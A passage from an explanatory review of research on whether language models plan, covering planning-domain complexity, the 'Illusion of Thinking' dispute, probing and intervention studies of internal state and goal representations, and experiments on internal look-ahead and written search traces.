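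A simple routine produces valid plans in Blocksworld, but finding the shortest plan is *NP-hard*. With every known method that always finds the shortest plan, the time needed can grow explosively as blocks are added, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable. Sokoban is harder still, because even deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A short, fast program like the Gripper loop almost certainly can't solve every case. When Silver and colleagues tested GPT-4, its answer correctly stated that Sokoban has no simple strategy, but this is well known and the answer probably repeated something from the training text. GPT-4's answer for Slitherlink,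 a less famous puzzle, did not identify the same difficulty.

These classifications apply to whole families of tasks, whose size can grow without limit. A particular Sokoban puzzle can still be trivial, and a set of small Blocksworld tasks may never require a difficult choice.

If models mainly ran routines, they should do best against classical planners in domains that have an easy routine. The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues partly supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its largest leads in the repetitive domains, Spanner and Childsnack, and it trailed in Sokoban. Its lead in Blocksworld also fits, because any valid plan counted and the model didn't have to find a shortest plan, which is the NP-hard part.

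Floortile doesn't fit so well. A robot in this domain can't step on a tile it has painted and can easily block its own way, yet Gemini solved more tasks than any of the three planners did.

Miconic is the clearest exception in the other direction. With a single elevator, the routine is simple: for each passenger, go to their floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. Yet Gemini and GPT-5 each failed on about a fifth of the tasks, and the planners on none. Both models probably thought of the routine, but the plans are very long. A model that got 99.9 per cent of its actions right, with independent mistakes, would complete a plan as long as LAMA's longest (1,438 actions) only about 24 per cent of the time. So the models may have done worse than the planners because they made mistakes in carrying out the routine, something ordinary programs do perfectly. Knowing where the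 failed plans first went wrong would help to settle this.

### What a failure shows

The argument over models' failures became public in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. They used four puzzles that can be made larger step by step, including Blocksworld. Two of the others, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, caused most of the dispute.

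In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Like Gripper, the puzzle has an easy optimal routine, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves), and around that point they started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

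In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude typically made its first mistake within about four moves. The models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. So not knowing the routine can't have been the main problem.

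Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. He credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. He is plainly right that the models received a zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles, since the boat held three people and the puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases and point out that the models were already failing at three pairs. Lawsen also says that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he presents no answers in which a model does so.

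His other main objection is that long solutions don't fit in the models' output. But by his own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. He suggests that the models abbreviated their answers rather than running out of room, and he quotes one output with a note that the pattern continues and the rest will be left out. Some answers may have failed this way. But with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first hundred or so of 1,023. These lists contained illegal moves, which abbreviating a correct solution would not produce.

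Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. These programs resemble the ones GPT-4 wrote for Gripper, but the Tower of Hanoi program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled it.

A constant rate of mistakes doesn't explain the collapse either. One mistake in every 40 moves would fit the typical failure with eight disks, but at that rate a model would finish the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, and Claude almost always finished it. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Each move apparently becomes harder as the number of disks grows, although the routine stays the same and a program running it wouldn't become less accurate.

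Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. Although each answer was short, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They rarely broke a rule but often moved disks back and forth without making progress, which does not match the routine.

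Their River Crossing results are more revealing, because they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, even though their solutions are far shorter. With a boat for four, the solver can repeat a loop much like Gripper's, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so the loop never breaks the safety rule, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the pairs have to split up. Most combinations then break the rule sooner or later, and the solver has to look ahead to find one that doesn't. Under the same rules, Gemini thus did well on a long task with a simple routine and badly on short tasks that seem to require search.

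## Whether the network represents states, actions and goals

Since a routine and a search can produce the same plan, some researchers record the network's activations while it works on a task. They then check whether anything in those activations represents the left hand being full, or the goal of getting `ball1` into `roomb`.

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go through five conditions that different theories impose. Three of them translate easily into demands on a model writing a Gripper plan, each asking for more than the one before:

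- The activations carry the information. Someone who saw only the numbers could tell whether the left hand is free.
- The model uses the information. If someone changed the numbers to the pattern for a full hand, the model would stop writing picks with that hand.
- The activations are organised like the thing they represent. Picking up `ball1` and picking up `ball2` would change them in corresponding ways, and dropping the ball would reverse the change.

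### Probes, interventions and Othello-GPT

A *probe* tests whether a model's activations carry a particular piece of information. For Gripper, a researcher would run the model on many half-finished plans, record the activations after each action, and use a program to label each recording by whether `(free left)` is true at that point. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the activations. If it also predicts the label correctly on plans it hasn't seen, the activations carry the information.

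The classifier has to be simple, often just a weighted sum of the activations, because a powerful one might work out the state even if the model had not. The text of a half-finished plan is enough to determine the state, so if the activations merely retained that text, a powerful enough classifier could learn the rules of Gripper and derive the state from it.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this worry using Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. Li's team trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to write mostly legal moves. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But perhaps the activations held only the list of moves, and the probes had learned how moves change the board.

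To test this, Li and colleagues used an *intervention*, altering the activations to indicate a different board and letting the model continue. It then wrote moves that fitted the altered board, even for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, which can't have come up in training. A list of moves stored in the activations wouldn't explain that, so Othello-GPT apparently uses something like a board. It may not always do so, since Goldstein and Levinstein cite later evidence that some of its legal moves depend on a collection of rules of thumb. Othello-GPT only had to continue games, not win them, so the experiment provides evidence about states and possible moves but not about goals.

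### Actions

Researchers can test whether a model can identify what an action requires and changes by giving it questions to answer. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) contains questions generated from the PDDL files of 13 domains, including Grippers. In one type, the model is given a state described in English and has to determine whether a given action is possible. In another, it has to identify which facts hold after an action, including facts the action doesn't change. In a third, it has to determine whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan.

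These are the 2024 scores, in per cent. The first number is for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50, and the second for questions with four options, where guessing gives 25:

| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this action possible? | 96.9 / 89.2 | 93.1 / 95.4 |
| What holds after this action? | 94.6 / 90.0 | 97.7 / 96.2 |
| Is this sequence a valid plan? | 61.5 / 53.9 | 90.0 / 63.1 |

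GPT-4o judged single actions well, yet it was among the four models whose Gripper plans contained an impossible action about half the time. One likely reason is that each question about a single action states the current facts, while a model writing a plan has to keep track of them. Judging a whole sequence of actions also requires keeping track of the facts, and scores on that task are much lower.

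*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the answer options, so a model has to write out the possible actions itself. With few exceptions, the tested models scored below 65 per cent, and *ACPBench Hard* concludes that they lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying what can be done in a given state. This seems too strong. The four-ball Gripper task has 36 actions, ten of which are possible at the start, including the pointless move from `rooma` to itself. A model that judged each action correctly 97 per cent of the time, as GPT-4o did on the yes-or-no questions, would get all 36 right only about a third of the time if its errors were independent. Someone who understood the domain might also leave out the pointless move.

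The best evidence on current models comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave the 1,040 questions of ACPBench Hard to Qwen3.8 and to models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Scores for the leading models of 2026 don't seem to be public.

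Huang and colleagues used a method from educational testing to estimate how many separate abilities explain the models' right and wrong answers, and found that two fitted better than one. The first is judging whether actions are possible, what they change and whether a plan is valid, and it improved with larger models and written reasoning. The second is judging which facts could ever become true and which facts every plan has to make true on the way, and it hardly improved. The researchers also gave the models files for recording a search, with lists of visited states and dead ends, but for seven of the eight models that could use the files, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary written reasoning.

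The split matches the trouble models had with unsolvable Gripper tasks. Recognising that a locked door blocks the next move takes only the first ability, while recognising that no sequence of actions will get a ball past the door takes the second. The statistical evidence for the split is fairly modest, though. Huang and colleagues predicted 86.1 per cent of held-out answers by assuming two abilities, compared with 84.7 per cent by assuming one.

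They also trained a probe to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. It was right 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for the models' own judgements. The activations may have carried information that the models failed to use. But unlike the models, the probe had learned from labelled examples, and it may have picked up superficial signs of a wrong answer.

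Knowing what actions do isn't enough to produce a plan, as an experiment in the original ACPBench paper illustrates. Kokel and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Granite model on their questions from eight domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. Its average score on the yes-or-no questions in those domains rose from 51 to 96 per cent. On PlanBench, the trained model solved nearly twice as many Blocksworld tasks as before, but about the same number of Logistics tasks.

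### States

A plan lists actions without saying what is true after each one. A model could update a full description of the state after every action, as VAL does, or it could look facts up when it needs them. To check whether the left hand is free, it would find the last action that used that hand. The hand is full if that action was a pick and free if it was a drop. If no action has used the hand, the answer is in the starting state. The last action that mentions `ball1` gives that ball's location in the same way. These lookups are always right in an executable Gripper plan, so a model could write correct plans without ever having the whole state in its activations.

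Probing studies have looked at worlds a little like this, though without a goal. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), one world consists of beakers of coloured liquid whose contents change. The study tested whether probes could predict each beaker's final contents from the activations of two early language models, BART and T5, on the words that described its *initial* contents. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that such probes had some success, but found that the models' own predictions did not match that success, so either the models had not captured the state or they were not using it.

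More recent work suggests that models don't go through the states in order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) used sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three objects. A network processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The longest sequence for which a probe could read the final order grew exponentially with depth. If each layer applied a fixed number of shuffles, this length would grow only in proportion to depth. Exponential growth fits a method that merges neighbouring shuffles into larger ones. Some of the models also used a shortcut. By about the second layer, their activations showed whether the overall shuffle was odd or even, which narrows the six possible orders to three.

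*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Llama-3.1-70B, using objects in boxes. The model seems to process the state changes in parallel. If it worked through them one by one, probes should find earlier states in earlier layers and later states in later ones, but they didn't, even when the researchers counted only examples that the model answered correctly.

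In Gripper, a successful probe for `(free left)` wouldn't show that the model maintains a state, because the next action may depend on that fact. A better test would probe for facts that the next action doesn't depend on, such as the location of `ball4` when the model is about to drop `ball1`. If a simple probe can still read that location, and changing the model's representation of it affects where the model later goes to fetch the ball, a maintained state becomes the more likely explanation.

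### Representations that change during reasoning

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* examines a network's internal representations during a planning task. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues studied QwQ-32B on 300 four-block puzzles, using 15 sets of substitute names. One set calls picking up a block *attack*, and another calls it *illuminate*. The researchers wanted to know whether the network comes to represent the two words similarly.

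Researchers averaged the activations at every mention of an action in a stretch of written reasoning, then subtracted the average over all actions to isolate what was distinctive about that action. As the reasoning went on, the resulting vectors for *attack* and *illuminate* became more similar, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. They also became more similar to the vector for picking up a block in ordinary Blocksworld. The vectors for stacking and unstacking stayed closer to each other than to those for the other two actions. So the activations were increasingly organised by what the actions do rather than by what their names normally mean.

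The model QwQ was built from had no reasoning training, yet it showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ's text. Reasoning training therefore doesn't seem to create this ability. It teaches a model to write the long text in which the ability is useful.

To find out whether the model uses these representations, the researchers took them from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the activations early in new puzzles, keeping two thirds of the original signal. In a separate experiment they subtracted the representations instead. The table shows the clearest effects, in percentage points of accuracy:

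| Intervention | Layers | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix in representations from the same set of names | 20 | +1.6 |
| Mix in representations averaged over all sets | 20 | +1.8 |
| Mix in representations averaged over all sets | 40 | +1.4 |
| Mix in random numbers | 20 | −0.4 |
| Subtract the representations, compared with subtracting mismatched ones | 10 to 30 | −2.9 (± 1.1) |

The effects go in the right direction, but they are small. There were 14 sets of names with about 100 puzzles each, so a gain of 1.8 points is about 25 extra puzzles out of 1,400. The three gains in the table are the largest of eight the researchers tested, and none would be statistically significant after a standard correction for eight tests. One set of names gained 11 points, but that was the best result from several layers.

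The controls raise further doubts. Giving each action the representation of a different action hurt performance in the middle layers, as expected, but in the late layers it helped about as much as the correct representation. QwQ also stayed reasonably accurate when every action had the same representation for part of the reasoning, perhaps because it could recover the meanings from the rest of the text.

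The researchers left out the fifteenth set of names, which consists of random strings, because QwQ still recognised the puzzles as Blocksworld and solved 65 per cent of them. When the actions were called *plant*, *harvest*, *nurture* and *prune*, it solved 5 per cent. Apparently the network still associates names that belong together with their old meanings, which makes it harder for it to give them new ones.

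### Swapping the goal

These interventions changed the representations of actions and facts, not of goals. Gripper would be a good domain in which to test goals, because a different goal can require a different first action from the same starting state. Suppose all four balls are in `rooma`, and a researcher writes three prompts:

| Prompt | Robot starts in | Goal | First action of a shortest plan |
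| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | `rooma` | `ball1` and `ball2` in `roomb` | pick `ball1` or `ball2` |
| Y | `rooma` | `ball3` and `ball4` in `roomb` | pick `ball3` or `ball4` |
| Z | `roomb` | `ball3` and `ball4` in `roomb` | move to `rooma` |

The researcher could record the activations just before the model writes its first action, and train a probe to distinguish the goal in X from the goal in Y. The probe would almost certainly succeed, but this would be very little evidence that the network represents the goal, because the prompt names the balls to be moved and the probe would also succeed on a network that only retained those words.

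As a control, a researcher can add a cancelled order to each prompt. X would include a statement that an earlier order to move `ball3` and `ball4` no longer applies, and Y would include the same statement about `ball1` and `ball2`. Both prompts then name all four balls, and the researcher can vary which order comes first. The researcher then uses a second probe to read the cancelled order from the activations. If this probe is as accurate as the probe for the real goal, the activations may just contain a record of the prompt. If it is much less accurate, the network treats the real goal differently from other information in the prompt.

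The probe might also be detecting the next action rather than the goal, since in X and Y the goal determines which balls the robot can sensibly pick up first. Prompt Z can distinguish these possibilities because it has the same goal as Y, but its first action is a move. A probe that detects the goal should classify Z with Y.

The researcher then runs the model on Y, saves the activations from some middle layers at the last token before the answer, and inserts them at the same layers and position while the model runs on X. If these activations contain a goal that the model uses, the model should now pick up `ball3` or `ball4`, although its prompt still asks for the other two. Either ball would be correct, so the researcher measures their combined probability. As a control, swapping in activations from a reworded version of X should leave the choice unchanged.

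The location of the swap determines what it tests. Replacing the activations for the whole goal sentence in every layer would amount to giving the model a different prompt, while replacing only the last layer's activations at the last token would replace the answer itself. Only a swap between these extremes can provide evidence about a goal that the network has extracted from the text but not yet turned into an action.

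Even there, a swap from Y could transfer the decision to pick up `ball3` rather than the goal itself. A swap from Z would be more convincing because Z's first action was a move, so if the model then picks up `ball3` or `ball4` in X, it can't have copied that action. If it writes a move, the result is ambiguous, because the swap may have carried over the robot's position. Averaging the activations for each goal over many starting states, much as Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged over names, would remove most of what is specific to one position or first action.

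After the first pick, the model can attend to its prompt again and may return to the original goal. If the researcher repeats the swap before each action, the robot should deliver `ball3` and `ball4` and then stop. The plan should also stay executable, since changing the goal shouldn't disrupt the model's representation of which hand is full.

A failed swap would be weak evidence that the model has no goal representation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which it had to answer at once. Most individual copies failed to produce the right answer, but for Llama 3.1 8B, at least one copy worked for all but 350 of 9,120 questions. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong place to copy activations. Trying up to 400 places per question may also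 produce a success by luck, so researchers should choose the place on one set of Gripper tasks and test it on another.

None of the studies described here included this experiment. They provide some evidence that networks represent states and actions, but they don't test whether a model writing a plan has a separate representation of the goal.

### An argument from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, try to reach a conclusion about representation without opening the network at all. They prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a *world model*, which here means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. The argument has four premises:

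1. The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, the rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.
2. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, and they can offer alternatives, so that achieving either of two things is enough. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
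3. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate* relative to a perfect agent.
4. When such an agent has to choose between two alternatives, its choice carries information about which is more likely to succeed.

An agent's choices can reveal its world model. Suppose the robot's left hand sometimes fails to grip. The agent has to attempt ten picks, and its first action commits it to either more than *k* successes or at most *k*. A good agent commits to the likelier outcome. If it switches from the first to the second when *k* reaches seven, the hand probably works about 70 per cent of the time. More attempts give a finer estimate.

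Richens and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that needs only the agent's choices. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a hand works 70 per cent of the time and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 for goals of depth 50 and 0.03 for goals of depth 500. At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no information. A second theorem shows that an agent need not contain a world model if it only has to bring about the right state with its next action.

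Gripper meets the first premise. It has finitely many states, the task description gives all the facts, and the robot can undo anything it does. Blocksworld meets it as well, but Sokoban doesn't, because some pushes are irreversible. (A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), concerns agents that can't see the whole state, which isn't a problem in classical planning.)

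Benchmark success is far from enough to establish the other premises. The goal of a standard Gripper task is a single final arrangement, so its depth is 1, even if the shortest plan has 125 actions. The theorem would require goals with several stages, such as taking `ball1` to `roomb`, bringing it back and then delivering `ball2`, as well as goals that offer alternatives. The simple Gripper loop solves every standard task but fails at this multi-stage goal because it never brings a ball back.

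The allowance for failure also disappears in Gripper. Because actions there always have the same outcome, and the theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, the agent's chance of achieving a given goal is either 0 or 1. Any failure rate below 1 therefore means that it never fails at an achievable goal, which rules out a model that solves 97 per cent of its tasks. For an agent that does qualify, the estimates would be exact, because *P*(1 − *P*) is zero when *P* is 0 or 1.

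Richens and colleagues found that the method can work under weaker conditions. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the method recovered the world's rules with a small average error. So it might also be possible to recover a world model from a language model with a good but imperfect record, provided that someone tested it on deep goals with alternatives.

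Even then, it would be unclear whether the world model was in the network or the prompt. A language model usually receives the rules of Gripper in its prompt, so its choices depend on both. A procedure that recovers the rules from those choices may only be recovering what the researcher put in the prompt. Leaving the rules out would help, as long as the language model could learn them only by acting. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Showing that would require intervening on the activations, as in Othello-GPT.

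## Planning inside the network and planning in written reasoning

A model that keeps track of the current state could still choose each action without looking further ahead. A correct plan doesn't show whether the model looked ahead, especially if a reasoning model wrote thousands of words first. The model may have used *internal planning*, in which the network's activations represent a later action or state before the model writes it, and this representation affects what the model writes in between. Or the model may have searched for a plan in its written reasoning and copied out the best one it found. Either could happen without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

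### The second pick

In the three-room task, `ball1` and `ball2` have to go from A to B, and `ball3` and `ball4` from A to C. Suppose the first line of a model's plan picks up `ball1`. If the model picks up `ball2` next, it can still finish in the minimum of 11 actions, but if it picks up `ball3` or `ball4`, it will need at least 13. It has to make this choice before it has written any move or drop.

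If the network is planning internally, its activations at this point should represent something about the coming delivery, such as the robot dropping both balls in B. If researchers changed that representation to a delivery of `ball1` and `ball3`, the model should pick up `ball3` instead.

But a model could also choose `ball2` by following a learned rule to take another ball that belongs in the same room as `ball1`, without representing any later move or drop. A probe would struggle to distinguish this from planning. The goal places `ball2` in room B, so activations that encode the goal and the chosen ball are enough to predict the line `drop ball2 roomb right` well before the model writes it.

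*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also argues that predictable output isn't evidence of planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far in advance, though counting in twos takes no planning. The ordinary Gripper routine is nearly as predictable. The paper therefore defines planning by what a representation causes. A representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). In the Gripper example, the later action is dropping `ball2` in B, and the preparation is picking it up.

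A different task can at least rule out the simple habit of grouping balls by destination. Suppose two balls in A belong in B, one ball in A belongs in C, and one ball in C belongs in A. The robot has already picked up one of the balls for B. If it follows the habit and takes the other ball for B, the whole plan needs at least 12 actions, but if it takes the ball for C, it can finish in 11. It goes to C, drops the ball that belongs there, and picks up the one for A. It then returns to A, drops that ball, picks up the second ball for B, and delivers both B balls together. A model that reliably made this choice would be doing more than grouping by destination, though it might still be following a more elaborate habit.

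### Look-ahead in Blocksworld

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for internal planning in Blocksworld. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to fill in the missing block at each step of a shortest plan. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61 and 63 per cent of the plans. The researchers then studied 400 puzzles that the models had solved.

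At the first step, a probe on Llama 2 could predict the answer to the sixth step 51 per cent of the time. A random guess among six blocks would be right about 17 per cent of the time, but someone who read only the goal could guess correctly at least a third of the time. The last block to move must end up on top of its stack or alone on the table, so the answer is either a block that is second from the top in one of the goal's stacks, or the table. With six blocks, there are never more than three such candidates. The 51 per cent is also the best result from several probes, each tested on about 80 puzzles. It is some evidence that the activations carry information about later steps, but much of that information could be about the goal.

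Men and colleagues also stopped the network from using the block names in the steps already written, and then restored one step at a time. In Vicuna, restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They take this as evidence that the models weren't preparing only for the next action. But a model that never looks ahead also needs the earlier steps, because they determine where the blocks are now. The experiment altered the record of past actions rather than a representation of a future one, so it doesn't show internal planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

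They also traced which parts of the text influenced each choice the models made. The description of the goal and the most recent actions stood out at every step. The models apparently kept using the goal, which helps in choosing the next action whether or not a model plans any further ahead.

### Rhymes

The best evidence of internal planning in language models comes from poetry, where the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

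When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They also injected features for chosen words at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. The model plans forward by picking the last word in advance, and backward by choosing earlier words that lead to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

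Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, searched for the same thing in three families of open models: Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Probes at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme, and did so better in larger models. The researchers then swapped activations between prompts, for example from a first line ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the substitute word, in per cent, when they swapped all layers at a single position:

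| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. A probe could also read the rhyme from the other two models' activations there, but those models seem to have used the first line's last word instead when producing the rhyme. From the probes alone, a researcher would have concluded that all three models were planning at the line break.

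Even the Gemma result isn't clear evidence of planning. The swapped activations come from a prompt with a different word in its first line, so they may carry only the sound that the second line has to match, not the particular word that will end it. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the words before the rhyme changed to lead up to it. They also used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each.

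### Growth with model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested for preparation directly, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" rather than the more common "a" before it reaches the noun. Choosing the article is a little like choosing the second ball, since both choices have to suit something that comes later.

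The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle-sized ones sometimes wrote "an" when they should have, and only the largest wrote it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. When the researchers boosted these features but held all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared. So the "accountant" features work partly through other features that select the article, and the result isn't just a chance association between "accountant" and "an" inside the network.

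In this task the models look ahead by only a word or two. In couplets, which need longer preparation, Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning. They strengthened the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The other words in the second line also changed, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. To test this, they removed the last word and asked the model to supply it, with the new rhyme still strengthened. The model produced that rhyme no more often after the altered line than after the original.

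The largest models showed some preparation over short phrases. For example, strengthening a feature for "night" in ordinary prose could make a model write "in the night". Such preparation became more common as models got larger, but these features appeared in only a few couplets.

Size isn't the whole explanation, because in Ma and Rui's study a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B made no use of the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training matters too. When a model learns by predicting existing text, choosing the wrong article has little effect, because the model still predicts the next word from text containing the correct article. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from its earlier choices, so its training may encourage planning more. Reasoning models are partly trained this way, but these experiments didn't compare models trained with and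 without this method.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The evidence of internal planning is stronger for a network that isn't a language model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. The network takes an 8 × 8 board with four boxes as input and outputs one move at a time. Its designers gave it no search procedure or explicit model of what its moves do.

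For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had apparently computed information that wasn't obvious from its input. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers saw these routes grow from both ends. In some examples, the network replaced a short route with a longer one after the short route turned out to be blocked.

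To find out whether the routes mattered, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows the success rates in per cent, with the control in brackets:

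| Layer | Change to the player's route | Change to a box's route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 (33.7) | 56.2 (31.5) |
| 2 | 90.1 (29.8) | 72.7 (30.9) |
| 3 | 98.8 (27.8) | 80.6 (4.1) |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, presumably by disrupting the short route, but much less often. The Blocksworld study lacked this kind of experiment, which changes a representation of future actions and then checks the whole course of play.

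The network also used extra time. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its later play became steadily more accurate. During training, the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared together with the representations of the routes. A network acting only from fixed habits would gain little from the delay, so this suggests some form of search.

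The result shows that a network can learn to plan internally from reward alone, but not that language models do. The Sokoban network's memory has a separate place for every square and carries over from one move to the next, which suits it to planning a route. A language model has no memory laid out like the board, and it runs through its layers only once for each token.

### Written reasoning as a notebook

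A language model can compensate for that limit by writing out its reasoning, because it can reread that text when it computes later tokens. In the three-room task, a model could note how long the plan would be for each possible first load, and then begin its answer with `ball1` and `ball2`. It could also write down the state after each action, so that it wouldn't have to work out again which hand is free.

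Researchers have trained networks to keep such notes in a fixed format. *Beyond A\** (2024) describes training data for mazes and Sokoban in which a record of an A\* search precedes each plan. The record shows which positions the search has explored and which it has reached but not yet explored. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses number puzzles, and its records contain the word BACK wherever the search abandons a path and returns to an earlier state.

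Text of this kind looks like search, but a network could learn to write it without relying on what it has written. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* explicitly doesn't assume that its trained model runs A\* internally or stores the alternative states. The model is trained only to predict the next token of the record and the answer.

### Training on the wrong notes

Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of such notes matters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Some learned from 500,000 mazes, each with a record of an A\* search and a correct path. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the records shuffled, so that each maze came with the record for a different one. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that each network solved.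 The mazes were of the same type as those it had trained on:

| Search records in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0 | not reported |
| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The networks with the wrong records did at least as well as those with the right ones. Whenever a network with the wrong records wrote a correct path, the record before it was not a valid search of that maze, so the path can't have come from following the search. But the network that wrote no record did very badly on the loop-free mazes.

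So the records helped for some reason other than their apparent meaning. They may have given the network more room to compute. Each token takes another pass through the layers, and the activations can carry results forward even if the token itself is irrelevant. The network must have done much of the computation in its activations, because a maze without loops has only one direct route, and the correct first turn can depend on walls at the far end. If so, the experiment is evidence that the network partly worked out the path internally, over thousands of tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest instead that the extra text acts like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whatever the text means to a reader. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

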